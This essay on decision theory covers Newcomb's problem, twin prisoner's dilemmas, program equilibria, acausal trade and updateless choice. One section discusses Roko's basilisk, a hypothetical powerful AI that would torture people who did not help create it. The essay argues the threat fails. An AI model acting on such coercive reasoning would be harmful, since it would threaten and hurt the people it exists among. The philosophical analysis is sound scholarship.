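- Defect: p × $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,001,000 = $1,001,000 − $1,000,000p

Cooperating is worth more when p, the probability that the other agent makes the same choice, is above 0.5005, the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem. The threshold is this low because the agent stands to gain $1,000,000 and risks only $1,000. In Hofstadter's version, two cooperators get $3 each, two defectors get $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator gets $5 while the cooperator gets nothing. With these payoffs, cooperating is worth more only when p is above 5/7, or about 71%.

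Using a single p assumes that a match is equally likely whether the agent cooperates or defects. Lewis drops this assumption and requires the average of the two match probabilities to exceed 0.5005. To express the same condition another way, let x be the probability that the other player cooperates given that the agent does, and y the probability that he cooperates given that she defects. Her expected payoff is then $1,000,000x if she cooperates and $1,000,000y + $1,000 if she defects. On evidential reasoning, she should cooperate if x exceeds y by more than 0.001.

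| Other player | x | y | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 100% | 0% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Psychological twin, right 90% of the time | 90% | 10% | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| Stranger from a very cooperative town | 95% | 95% | $950,000 | $951,000 |
| Someone who always defects | 0% | 0% | $0 | $1,000 |
| Predictor who does the opposite of what he foresees | 0% | 100% | $0 | $1,001,000 |

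General similarity isn't enough, as the case of the stranger shows. Suppose the agent comes from the same town, where 95% of people cooperate, each for reasons of their own. The stranger is 95% likely to cooperate whatever she does, so her choice is no evidence about his, and defecting has the higher expected payoff by $1,000 in the evidential calculation. Any two residents make the same choice 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), but using 0.905 as p in the formula would wrongly make cooperating look far better than defecting.

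With the player who always defects, a match is certain if she defects and impossible if she cooperates, so Lewis's average is exactly 0.5, just under the threshold. No decision theory tells her to cooperate with him if all she wants is money. The contrary predictor's choice does depend very strongly on hers, but she should take advantage of that by defecting, so dependence alone is not a reason to cooperate.

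Once an agent has taken a shared background into account, her own choice may also give her no further evidence about the other agent's. Suppose half of all families raise children who cooperate 90% of the time, the other half raise children who cooperate 10% of the time, and siblings from the same family otherwise decide independently. An observer who knows nothing about the family and sees one sister cooperate should put the chance that the other cooperates at 82%. If he sees her defect, he should put it at 18%. But the sister knows which sort of family she comes from. If it is the cooperative sort, she should put the chance that her sibling cooperates at 90%, whatever she chooses herself. Her p differs from the observer's because it has to be the probability of a match given everything she knows while deliberating, with only her conclusion left open, and she knows more than he does.

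A causal agent rejects the calculation even when p is well above the threshold, because x and y are the wrong probabilities for his purpose. As in Newcomb's problem, he uses a single probability for both options. According to the Alignment Forum's encyclopedia entry *Roko's Basilisk*, on a thought experiment discussed below, CDT "tacitly assumes" that the two choices are independent. This fairly describes the arithmetic, but the agent needn't believe that the choices are independent. Lewis, for example, was ready to defect against a perfect replica.

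### Lewis's replicas

Lewis argues that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem by changing one condition of Newcomb's problem in small steps. In its original form, the condition is that the agent gets the million if and only if someone has predicted that she will not take the thousand.

Lewis first points out that nobody has to make a prediction. A computer could run a process whose result would justify a prediction, then send a pulse of current to a machine that puts the money in the box. The agent's decision problem would be the same even if no one ever thought about what she would do.

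The best way to predict an agent's choice in Newcomb's problem is to simulate it, by building a replica of the agent, putting it in a replica of her situation, and seeing whether it takes its thousand dollars. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a working scale model 148 times smaller, or a pattern of beads on an abacus. Even a poor replica will do, and the easiest one to find is another person in the same situation. If that person is the other prisoner, Newcomb's problem becomes the prisoner's dilemma.

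Schmidt-Petri uses the resemblance to make the predictor less mysterious. The prisoners' situation is symmetrical, so two players who both want to maximise their payoffs will behave alike, and foreseeing this requires no supernatural powers. That seems right, but two consistent defectors also behave alike, so the symmetry doesn't settle what the players should do.

Several philosophers think Lewis claimed too much. José Luis Bermúdez objected that identifying the prisoner's dilemma with Newcomb's problem removes the outcomes that make the dilemma puzzling, those where one prisoner defects on a partner who cooperates. Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, replied that this objection is unsound. The low threshold seems to help Lewis here, because a prisoner who is 51% confident of a match still gives a mismatch a 49% chance. Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem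 are prisoners' dilemmas*, holds that only some prisoner's dilemmas are Newcomb problems side by side. Lewis himself noted that if the partners are too unlike, or both inclined to choose at random, both conceptions of rationality recommend defecting, though he thought one could still call the case a version of Newcomb's problem.

Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, objects to Lewis's remark that such dilemmas are common in real life. The usual examples are trade barriers, price-setting by two rival firms, and arms races, in which the same parties meet repeatedly. Cooperating today can lead a partner to cooperate tomorrow, so a player in a repeated game has a causal reason to cooperate. This is a good objection to using everyday dilemmas as evidence about one-boxing. It is a weaker objection to Lewis's claim that a Prisoners' Dilemma is a Newcomb problem,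 because that claim concerns a single round. Woodward also observes that Newcomb's predictor, unlike a prisoner, doesn't seem to want anything for himself. Lewis can reply that his argument is about the problem facing the agent, whose million depends on what the other party does, whatever he wants.

### Twenty friends of Hofstadter

Hofstadter tested his idea by writing to twenty friends. Each had to reply with C (cooperate) or D (defect), which counted as their move against each of the other nineteen, with the $3, $1, $5 and $0 payoffs. Each would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. They could not consult one another, and he told them they were all about equally bright.

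He expected most of them to see the symmetry and cooperate. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so the defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. Even some cooperators had reasons unrelated to symmetry. One tossed a coin, one didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector, and Daniel Dennett said he would rather be the person who bought the Brooklyn Bridge than the one who sold it.

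Scott Buresh assumed in his reply that everyone was going through the same mental process as he was. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, inferred that six or seven people would cooperate, and worked out that defecting would then pay about three times as much, so he defected. Hofstadter objected that Buresh had treated his wavering, but not his conclusion, as evidence about the others. If the others were following the same process, they would do the same final calculation and defect too.

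Buresh may still have been right to defect. One participant in *Hofstadter's Superrationality* argued that a player in this game is in effect choosing only for the block of people who reason about symmetry as she does. Suppose that k of the twenty players are in her block, including her, and that m players outside it cooperate regardless. If the block cooperates, she gets 3(k − 1 + m) dollars. If it defects, she gets 5m + (19 − m) dollars. When m is zero, cooperating earns her more if the block has at least eight members. When m is six, the block needs at least ten. Few if any of Hofstadter's friends reasoned this way, so the participant concluded that defecting was the right choice at the time.

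Another participant thought the opposite. Someone new to the problem who doesn't know how anyone else has played can judge only from her own choice, so that choice is strong evidence about the others. Someone who has read the studies already has a good idea of what people do, so her own choice adds little. Both arguments can be right. The second raises the gap between x and y for an uninformed player, and the first gives her a reason not to assume that the gap is large.

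Even people who see the symmetry can lose confidence in one another. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf devised a game in which twenty people sit alone, each facing a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Holding back seems the obvious choice until a player wonders whether another player might waver, notices that she has just wavered herself, and infers that the others are doing the same. If each of the other nineteen independently has more than about an 11% chance of pushing, she does better on average by pushing. Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt" and thought that clever players would succumb to it faster than slow ones.

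### Is superrationality just a shared bias?

A critic on LessWrong argued that superrationality is a bias rather than real rationality, and that it happens to help when enough other people share it. On this view, superrational players who win by cooperating are lucky that the other players share their bias, and by ordinary decision theory they should have gone along with the majority anyway.

One reply is that this last point is false in a prisoner's dilemma. In Hofstadter's game, a lone defector among nineteen cooperators gets $95 while each of them gets $54, so under causal decision theory (CDT) a player among cooperators should defect. The group also doesn't have to be a majority, as the block of eight out of twenty shows. A superrational player doesn't cooperate with everyone, and she defects against anyone she knows will defect on the usual grounds.

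The critic is right that superrational cooperation benefits people only when they are among others who share the reasoning behind it. Its defenders can accept this, because they recommend it only in those groups, and a policy isn't biased just because it works only where it is recommended. The causal decision theorist has a better objection, which is that each cooperator would have got more by defecting, even in a group that shares the reasoning. The cooperator will answer that if she had been the sort of reasoner who defects in such a group, she would have been in a different group. This is the same disagreement as in Newcomb's problem, and the success or failure of any particular group doesn't resolve it.

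### The voter in the rain

Acausal dependence looks most useful in ordinary life when applied to elections. A voter whose decision is correlated with many other people's seems to be deciding many votes at once. This may give her a reason to vote even if she thinks a one-in-a-million chance of casting the deciding vote would not be worth the effort.

How much her choice matters depends on who is in the bundle. Suppose she is tempted to stay home because of rain, and 2,000 people, including her, will either all go out or all stay in, because they weigh rain against voting in the same way. If they are split evenly between the two sides, their votes cancel and the bundle is worth nothing to her. If 1,100 are on her side and 900 are against, going out gains her side 200 votes and raises her chance of deciding the result to roughly one in 5,000, which is well worth an hour of her time. But if she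 also cares about the other 1,999 people's time, those 200 votes take 2,000 hours. That is ten hours per vote, compared with one hour if she considers only her own vote and her own time.

There are also probably fewer than 2,000 such people. Many vote out of habit, duty or enthusiasm, and would do so whatever she concluded about the rain. She needs the difference between the total turnout she should expect if she votes and the total she should expect if she doesn't. One LessWrong contributor who took acausal reasoning seriously still thought this difference might be close to one, which would make the usual calculation about right.

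Others replied that a reason like bad weather is simple enough for huge numbers of people to share, whether or not they have heard of decision theory. That is true of a voter who is put off by rain, but less so of one who votes because she has read the argument about correlated voters. Very few people base their decision on that argument, so she can infer little from her own choice about what other voters will do.

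### Programs that read each other

When the players are computer programs, one can check directly how another will decide. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which two people each submit a program to play for them, and each program can read the other's code. This relies on John von Neumann's idea that a program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

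Suppose both people submit this program: cooperate if the other program's text is identical to this one's; otherwise, defect. The texts are identical, so both programs cooperate. If one person submits anything else, the texts differ and the other person's program defects. With the payoffs used here, the person who deviated then gets at most $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. Neither person can gain by changing only her own program, so Tennenholtz calls this pair of programs a program equilibrium.

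He proves a more general result for games with any number of players. The players can submit programs that carry out an agreed combination of strategies but, if one player's program has a different text, hold that player to the lowest payoff the others can force on her. Any achievable set of payoffs can then be an equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least what the others could force on her. Similar theorems exist for repeated games, but this one needs only a single round.

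Causal reasoning is enough to explain why a person would submit the matching program. Her choice of text causes the other program's move, because the computer feeds the text to that program as input. A causal decision theorist should therefore submit the matching program if he expects the other person to do so. He needs that expectation because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. If the people choosing the programs are twins, each one's choice of text may also be evidence about the other's without causing it.

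The acausal question arises again once the programs are running. Suppose one of them deliberates instead of just comparing files. It has read the other's text, found it identical, and must now return an answer. That answer won't affect what the other program returns, so this is a twin prisoner's dilemma, and causal reasoning leads both programs to defect. A person who uses CDT may therefore have good reason to submit a program that doesn't use it. That is a question of commitment, separate from how the program should reason once it is running.

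Comparing texts is also fragile. If one person adds a blank space to her program, both programs defect. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies programs that run their opponents instead. This approach is relatively robust, because two such programs can be written quite differently and still cooperate. One such program cooperates outright 1% of the time. The rest of the time, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, until one of them happens to cooperate outright, after about a hundred levels on average. Each level above copies that move, so both programs cooperate. Against a program that always defects, this program cooperates only 1% of the time, so the defector earns about $11,000 on average.

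### Trade between strangers who never meet

LessWrong's wiki article on acausal trade imagines one agent that mainly needs time for its goals and another that mainly needs space. Suppose the time agent finds itself in a universe with plenty of space and very little time, and the space agent is stuck in the opposite situation. Each can spend its resources on its own goal, which is worth 1 to it, or on the other's goal, which is worth 10 to the other. A trade would go like this:

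1. The time agent works out that its surroundings would be worth much more to an agent that wanted space.
2. From general facts about which sorts of agents tend to arise, it infers that such an agent probably exists somewhere with time to spare.
3. It works out how that agent decides, and concludes that the space agent will help if and only if it expects agents like the time agent to help.
4. The space agent, in its own universe, reasons in the same way about the time agent.
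5. Each spends its resources on the other's goal. Neither ever learns whether the other did.

Each agent has to predict that the other exists, what it wants, and whether it helps only if it predicts help in return. The last is the hardest to predict and the most important. An agent that helps everybody gives a selfish partner no reason to help in return, just like the player who always cooperates.

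The gap between x and y applies here too. Let x now be the chance that a suitable partner exists and helps, given that the agent helps, and let y be the same chance given that the agent doesn't. Helping is worth 10x and keeping the resources is worth 10y + 1, so helping is better only if the gap is more than 0.1. If there is a 30% chance that a partner exists, and it would match the agent's choice perfectly, the gap is 0.3 and the trade is worthwhile. If an existing partner would be only 20 percentage points more likely to help when the agent helps, the gap falls to 0.06 and the agent should keep its resources.

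The wiki article describes several ways the agents could forecast each other's choices. They may know each other's source code, know that their minds are similar, or be able to simulate each other. The article also suggests that it may be enough to know that the other is a powerful optimiser with certain goals, because if one agent could gain by defecting, so could the other, and if both defected, both would lose. That conclusion does not seem to follow. The argument from symmetry works for twins because they are running the same reasoning, and two agents with different minds and goals may not be.

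Some LessWrong users doubt that anything less than a perfectly accurate simulation of the partner would be enough for a trade. Others expect rough patterns to be enough, just as one can predict a good deal about an economy without simulating each person in it. Nobody can currently test which view is right, and a failed trade would look exactly like a successful one to both parties.

People often ask why an agent shouldn't back out at the last moment, after its partner has committed. According to the wiki article, a good enough predictor would have foreseen that too. This is correct, but it depends heavily on how well the partner can predict. If only one party can forecast the other's choice, that party will foresee a defection and keep its resources. For a trade to happen, the weaker party must also own something the stronger one wants.

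### Roko's basilisk

In 2010 a LessWrong user, Roko, proposed a threat that would work in the same way. According to LessWrong's *Roko's Basilisk*, he argued that a sufficiently powerful AI would have an incentive to torture anyone who had imagined it but had not worked to create it. People who foresaw this would help build it sooner. Yudkowsky took the post down and banned the topic for five years, and the story spread. In 2014 the journalist David Auerbach wrote in *Slate* that LessWrong users were "freaked out". A later post, *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, objects that his article did not address how many of them, if any, believed the argument.

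In Roko's argument, a person reads a description of a future AI, forms an expectation about what it will do, and becomes frightened. Each of these events has ordinary causes in her own time. The AI does not reach back to put pressure on her, although newcomers sometimes imagine that it does. Its later behaviour could matter to her decision only through an accurate forecast, which is also how the agent's choice matters to the contents of Newcomb's box.

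In this story, though, the frightened person is the predictor. The argument assumes she can foresee the policy of a mind far more capable than her own, accurately enough that she would have been afraid if it was going to punish people and calm if it wasn't. It also assumes that the AI will exist, that it will know she could predict its policy, and that she would give in.

The assumption about her forecast is the weakest. She has no access to the AI's code and can't simulate it, so her fear comes from a blog post and would be the same whatever the AI eventually did. The chance that she helped is therefore the same whether or not the AI punishes, and the gap between x and y is zero. By the time the AI exists, she has already helped or not helped, and torturing her would use resources and gain nothing. The LessWrong entry similarly argues that a theory that allows agents to keep acausal promises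 and carry out acausal threats does not by itself leave them open to blackmail. Such blackmail would require a great deal of shared information and trust, which the two parties here don't have.

She could also refuse. If the AI could foresee that people like her ignore such threats, it would have no reason to make one, and if it couldn't, the argument fails anyway. If imagining an agent were enough to obligate her to it, she could just as easily imagine another AI that punishes everyone who helped build the first.

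## Are precommitment and updateless choice the same thing as acausal reasoning?

Someone who refuses to give in to threats, because people don't bother threatening those who won't give in, may only be planning ahead, though her reasoning can sound acausal. If she announces the policy and makes it hard to abandon, the announcement causes people to leave her alone, so making it is rational under CDT.

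Precommitment, updateless choice and acausal reasoning are different things, though people often confuse them in cases like this, and an agent can do any one without the other two. *Precommitment* means binding oneself in advance to do something, even if one later no longer wants to. *Updateless choice* means picking the policy that is best before one takes one's observations into account, and then following it. *Acausal reasoning* here means taking into account a link between one's choice and something the choice does not cause.

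### Two offers to a causal agent

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a test from Yudkowsky's earlier work in which a causal agent may sign either of two binding commitments. One obliges him to take only one box in Newcomb's problem and takes effect before the predictor makes her forecast. The other obliges him not to smoke in the smoking lesion problem and takes effect before any cancer has spread.

He signs the one-box commitment. The predictor will then be studying a man who is going to take one box, so the chance of a full box rises from 1% to 99% and his expected winnings rise from $11,000 to $990,000. He would pay up to $979,000 to make this commitment. He refuses the no-smoking commitment because he would give up pleasure he values at $1,000 without changing his chance of cancer.

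Yudkowsky and Soares use this against Gibbard and Harper's view that the two problems call for the same treatment. If a causal agent wants to bind himself in one problem but not in the other, the problems must differ in a way that matters to decisions. That seems right, but he can explain the difference within his own theory. Signing before the forecast affects what the predictor forecasts, while signing at any time has no effect on whether he has the lesion. He also turns down the one-box commitment if it is offered after the predictor has gone, since by then it can only cost him $1,000. The timing of the offer doesn't matter to an agent who takes one box because of the link between choice and forecast, since she was going to take one box anyway.

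Keeping the commitment needn't involve unusual reasoning either. Suppose he has put down a $2,000 deposit, which he forfeits if he takes both boxes. Taking the extra box would then gain him $1,000 but lose him $2,000, so he leaves it for ordinary causal reasons.

### A ride out of the desert

Evidential agents sometimes need commitments too. In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver stops. The driver will take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce this once they arrive, but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. The agent values her survival at $1,000,000. If she reaches the city, should she pay?

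A causal agent refuses to pay once the ride is over, because paying would get him nothing. An evidential agent also refuses, because she already knows that she was rescued, and paying would be evidence only that she was $1,000 poorer. If these agents can foresee that they would refuse, they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave them where they are.

Assume that the driver is equally accurate about people who would pay and people who wouldn't. Their average losses are then:

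- Would pay: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990
- Would not pay: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

With these stakes, the people who would pay do better whenever the driver is right more than about 50.03% of the time, which is barely better than chance.

Either agent would sign an enforceable contract in the desert. The signature would cause the driver to believe the promise, so nothing acausal is involved. An updateless agent pays without a contract. Once in the city, she follows the policy that was best before she knew whether the driver would believe her. That policy is to pay, so she does, though nothing forces her to.

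The evidential agent refuses to pay even though EDT is an acausal theory, so acausal reasoning alone does not guarantee payment. Before the rescue, her willingness to pay was strong evidence about whether she would be rescued. Once she knows that she was, paying gives her no further evidence about it.

### Two transparent boxes

Many people feel that a rational person would pay the driver. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with transparent Newcomb, a problem they credit to Drescher, which has the same structure but where the common opinion is the opposite. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor has put $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if she forecast that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind. The agent walks in and sees both boxes full.

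The predictor must forecast what the agent would do on seeing a particular observation. Suppose it instead forecast simply what she will do, and she takes one box exactly when the million is missing. If the predictor forecasts one box and puts the million in, she takes both. If it forecasts both and leaves the million out, she takes one. Either forecast would be wrong. MacDermott and colleagues explain that a forecast of her response to one observation avoids this loop because it is a forecast about her decision rule.

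When the agents can see the million, the causal agent compares $1,001,000 for both boxes with $1,000,000 for one, and takes both. The evidential agent does the same. In the ordinary problem her choice was evidence about what was in the box, but here she can already see what is in it.

An updateless agent compares whole policies instead. If the predictor is 99% accurate, the four policies have these average winnings:

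| If the million is there | If it is missing | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one box | Take one box | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one box | $10,010 |

She follows the top row, so she leaves the $1,000 behind. For the person with the barometer and the umbrella, choosing a policy gave the same result as choosing an act after each reading, because her policy didn't affect the weather. Here the predictor considered what the agent would do, so her policy affects what she is likely to see.

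An updateless agent still uses evidence, although the name can suggest otherwise. She looks to see which column of the table she is in, and if the million is missing she takes both boxes. But she doesn't re-rank the rows when she sees the million. Fiona, who follows FDT, evaluates taking both boxes by imagining that the procedure she runs on seeing a full box returns "both". In that hypothetical, she would probably have been looking at an empty box, even though she can see that it is full.

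An evidential agent who heard about the problem beforehand would pay for a blindfold, because she would win more if she couldn't see into the box. Yudkowsky and Soares think a theory is seriously flawed if its followers can expect information to harm them. The blindfold is a kind of commitment, which keeps the agent from learning the fact that would change her mind, whereas an updateless agent learns the fact and sticks to her policy.

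The driver and the predictor both help only those they expect to give up $1,000 afterwards, yet people pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the framing explains the difference, because the vivid image in one story is death in the desert and in the other it is money sitting in a box. Cheating the driver also means betraying someone who saved your life, which could be a good reason to pay that has nothing to do with decision theory.

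### Updatelessness without acausal links

FDT is updateless, but it also relies on a graph with logical arrows. When Fiona leaves the $1,000 behind, a reader could easily think the arrows explain her choice.

MacDermott and colleagues find that an updateless agent can take one box without noncausal links. They consider updateless CDT, which evaluates decision rules before any observation but allows only physical causes in the graph. This agent takes one box because her rule was already in place when the predictor studied her, which is also why a causal agent choosing among rules would take one box in the ordinary Newcomb problem. An experimenter could discover the relevant probabilities by randomly assigning rules to people before the predictor studies them.

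The agent has to change the usual calculation in two ways, by choosing a rule and by setting aside the observation. If she chooses a rule but first conditions on having seen the million, the best rule is "take both when it is there", which is worth $1,001,000.

The updateless causal agent still defects against her twin, since her rule has no physical effect on his. Being updateless makes no difference in a game where each player chooses once, without seeing anything first.

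MacDermott and colleagues combine the two distinctions to get six theories. They call a theory "updateful" if it conditions on observations, as ordinary EDT and CDT do.

| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both | cooperate |
| CDT | both | both | defect |
| Updateful FDT | one box | both | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
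| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

(One sentence in the paper's section on CDT says "one-box" for transparent Newcomb, but the argument around it requires "two-box", and so does the paper's own table.)

In the table, a theory's answer to transparent Newcomb depends only on whether it is updateless, and its answer to the twins case depends only on whether it counts links that aren't physical causes. Ordinary Newcomb is a poor test of either feature, because either one can lead an agent to take one box. If someone says she would take one box, we still don't know whether she would cooperate with a twin or pay the driver.

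Whether updateless CDT is entirely causal seems to depend on whether the agent chose her rule before the predictor studied her. If she did, her deliberation caused the forecast in the usual way. If she first considers the problem with the boxes in front of her, her conclusion comes too late to have caused anything the predictor found. She then has to treat that conclusion as settling what her rule was all along, which is a non-causal link between her present choice and her past disposition. The graph doesn't show this link because it has a node for her rule but none for the thinking that leads her to it.

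### When the policy has already failed

An agent that has precommitted and an updateless agent can follow the same policy and still be in different positions. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who has information that would ruin both her and the agent. She has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay.

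When the letter arrives, causal and evidential agents both pay, since $1,000 is much less than $1,000,000. Their willingness to pay makes them good targets, and both would have paid beforehand for a binding commitment to refuse. Fiona refuses without one, because an agent with a policy of refusing hardly ever receives the letter.

Suppose the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time. A refuser then loses $900 on average and a payer loses $1,000, so Fiona's policy is still to refuse. She would pay if the error rate were above 0.1%. Now suppose she receives the letter. She knows that the blackmailer has mispredicted her and that the program is running. She could save $999,000 by paying, but she refuses, even though she has no contract binding her to do so.

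Causal decision theorists find this hard to accept, and it is the clearest drawback of being updateless. The evidential agent also counts non-causal links, yet it pays, so counting them does not by itself create the drawback.

### What would a causal agent turn into?

Instead of signing contracts one by one, a causal agent might rewrite how he makes decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares report that CDT recommends this if he can do it. Under that recommendation, he would stop using CDT for future problems but keep using it for any Newcomb-like problem already under way. LessWrong users call the resulting decision procedure son-of-CDT.

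Suppose one predictor scans him on Monday, he rewrites himself on Tuesday, and another predictor scans him on Wednesday. On Friday he will face a pair of boxes from each predictor. Both predictors are 99% accurate, and the Monday predictor took the coming rewrite into account. On Tuesday he reasons that the Wednesday predictor will detect whatever he writes now, so he writes "take one box" for that predictor's boxes. He writes "take both" for the Monday predictor's boxes, because that scan is over and nothing he writes can affect it.

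On Friday, then, his successor leaves the $1,000 behind in the Wednesday room but takes both boxes in the Monday room, though the boxes look the same and the predictors are equally good. He can expect $990,000 from the Wednesday boxes and $11,000 from the Monday ones. An agent who took one box in both rooms could expect $1,980,000. The causal agent can calculate this too, but it doesn't change his choice, because taking both boxes still dominates in the Monday room.

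Whether he cooperates with a twin also depends on whether it was copied before or after he wrote the rule on Tuesday. If somebody copies him on Wednesday, the copy will contain the rule, so writing "cooperate with copies made from now on" causes both of them to cooperate, and each gets $1,000,000. A copy made on Monday may well rewrite itself in the same way, but his rewriting doesn't cause that, so his successor defects against it.

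The successor ignores links that were fixed before the change because the agent who designed him ignored them, not because he is less able to notice them. That agent judged possible designs by their effects, and a rule that took the Monday scan into account would have had no good effects.

This makes it hard to say what a CDT agent would commit to in general. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, consider a predictor who works from the agent's DNA at birth. Any commitment the agent makes during his life comes too late to affect the prediction, so CDT recommends taking two boxes even if he decides in early childhood. If he could choose before birth and set his own genes, CDT would recommend taking one. So "what you would have wanted to commit to" has no definite meaning for a causal agent until we specify when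 the commitment is made.

A causal agent who missed his chance to commit may still have a reason to take one box. Cooper and colleagues discuss the suggestion that if the predictor works by simulating him, he can't be sure that he isn't the simulation. If he gives that a 50% chance, taking one box has a 50% chance of causing the predictor to put in $1,000,000 and a 50% chance of costing $1,000, for an expected gain of $499,500. He has made no commitment, and he is counting only what his act might cause. The argument assumes that a simulated agent would care about the real one's winnings, and it is less convincing when the predictor doesn't run a simulation.

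People disagree about whether it counts against CDT that it recommends its own replacement. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the correct decision theory to endorse its own use. They argue that if it is rational to commit to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as if one had, and that relying on commitments requires foresight and can take a lot of resources. The philosophers Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept that a rational agent may want to bind himself now and regret it later. People do this when they set alarm clocks, though usually not in response to a predictor.

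### Do useful commitments support acausal reasoning?

Supporters of acausal theories sometimes argue that agents who follow these theories will end up richer, so competition will favour such agents. DiGiovanni disputes this in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), though he is sympathetic to one-boxing in the standard problem and says he had to be dragged "kicking and screaming" to his conclusion.

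He argues that a causal agent can get the benefits claimed for acausal reasoning by making commitments. An agent who expects to meet predictors can commit to taking one box, and one who expects threats can commit to resisting them. Each commitment is rational under CDT because of what it causes, and neither requires acausal reasoning in cases where the agent had no chance to commit. The usefulness of a commitment is therefore no evidence that an agent should count non-causal links.

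One of DiGiovanni's examples comes from the decision theorist Nate Soares. Alice and Bob know that they will be offered one of two trades, with equal probability. In one, Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1. In the other, Bob gains $1,000,000 and Alice loses $1. They can't compensate each other afterwards. If both will accept whichever trade comes up, each expects to gain $499,999.50. Soares says that agents who follow logical decision theory, the family that includes FDT, can simply agree to accept. DiGiovanni replies that agents who follow causal decision theory could commit to accepting beforehand.

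Suppose, though, that nobody foresaw the trade and that Bob, facing a loss of $1, decides on the spot to be a logical decision theorist. We then need a reason to think Alice's decision is linked to his. Naming the same theory isn't enough, because they may model the problem differently or notice different evidence. Strangers need the same kind of reason in acausal trade.

DiGiovanni also doubts that everyday life contains many real Newcomb problems. Soares had described a job candidate whose demeanour affects both how boldly she acts and how much the interviewer likes her. If she resolves beforehand to be bold, every step is causal, since the resolution makes her look confident and the interviewer responds to that. If she arrives without having resolved anything, a bold answer near the end can't undo the impression she has already made.

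A commenter called interstice objected that if causal agents keep committing themselves to act as logical decision theorists would, this looks like competition favouring acausal theories. DiGiovanni answered that agents who act this way when a commitment influences other people's forecasts need not do so when it can't. On his view, competition favours agents whom others respond to well after observing them, which gives no advantage to agents who accept losses for the sake of influence they never had a chance to exert.

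They tested this on the counterfactual mugging, in which a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, he gives the agent $10,000 if he predicts that she would have paid him $100 on heads. On heads, he asks for the $100. A policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so a causal agent who knew what was coming would commit to it. According to interstice, an agent who didn't know would still have reason to commit broadly to paying in such situations, and would fall behind if she didn't. DiGiovanni considered an agent who never had the chance to commit before being asked for the $100. He thinks competition would work against agents who pay in that position.

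Which of them is right depends on whether the agents face separate coin tosses or share one. If many agents face separate tosses and the predictor reads the dispositions they happen to have, those disposed to pay collect $10,000 each when they see tails and lose $100 each when they see heads. They average $4,950 more than refusers, whether or not any of them ever made a commitment. If a single toss applies to everyone and lands heads, each payer loses $100 and nobody collects anything.

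Another commenter, Chris_Leong, thought that if causal agents often turn themselves into followers of FDT, it is broadly accurate to say that CDT is being outcompeted. DiGiovanni compared this with consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. A consequentialist may keep her promises by rule, because people who calculate each time tend to do more harm. Saying that she had given up consequentialism would be misleading, since she follows the rule because of its consequences.

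The comparison fits an agent who keeps CDT as his standard and adopts rules to meet it. It fits son-of-CDT less well, because he may no longer have that standard after the rewrite. Even so, he doesn't follow FDT, since he still takes both Monday boxes.

DiGiovanni cites evidence that learning can favour causal behaviour too. Bell and colleagues showed in 2021 that, under some assumptions, a common kind of program that learns by trial and error can settle only on policies it would have no reason to abandon if it expected to follow them. In Newcomb's problem, the only such policy is to take both boxes.

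None of this settles what an agent should do when no commitment could have come early enough to affect the prediction, as with the predictor who worked from DNA. A causal agent takes both boxes in that case, and at no earlier point in his life would he have wanted to commit to taking one. Anyone who thinks he should take only one has to argue directly from the link between his choice and the prediction.

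## If both sides accept the same causal facts, what do they still dispute?

They dispute which of those facts should guide a choice. The disagreement is easiest to find in a step-by-step version of the argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem:

1. The opaque box is already full or already empty.
2. Nothing the agent does now can causally influence which it is.
3. If the box is full, taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more than taking one. The same is true if it is empty.
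4. If one act has a better result than another in every possible state of the world, and the agent can't causally influence which state is actual, she should choose that act. (One-boxers reject this premise.)
5. So she should take both boxes.

One-boxers accept this kind of reasoning under some conditions. An evidential agent uses it when her choice is no evidence about which state is actual, and an FDT agent uses it when the state doesn't depend on the output of her decision function. The theories disagree about what the condition should be, but all of them need one, because without it the student in the exam example would be right to go out instead of studying.

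Schwarz's *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)* describes a subtler argument for two-boxing. The agent knows that she would prefer to take both boxes if she learned what was in the opaque one, whatever it contained. Suppose a friend who wants her to get as much money as possible has looked inside. The friend will hope she takes both boxes whether the opaque one contains a million or nothing, and it seems odd to act against the known wishes of a better-informed friend. This argument challenges an evidential agent, who would take both boxes if she could see into them. It has less force against FDT, whose followers would leave the $1,000 behind even if they could see the million.

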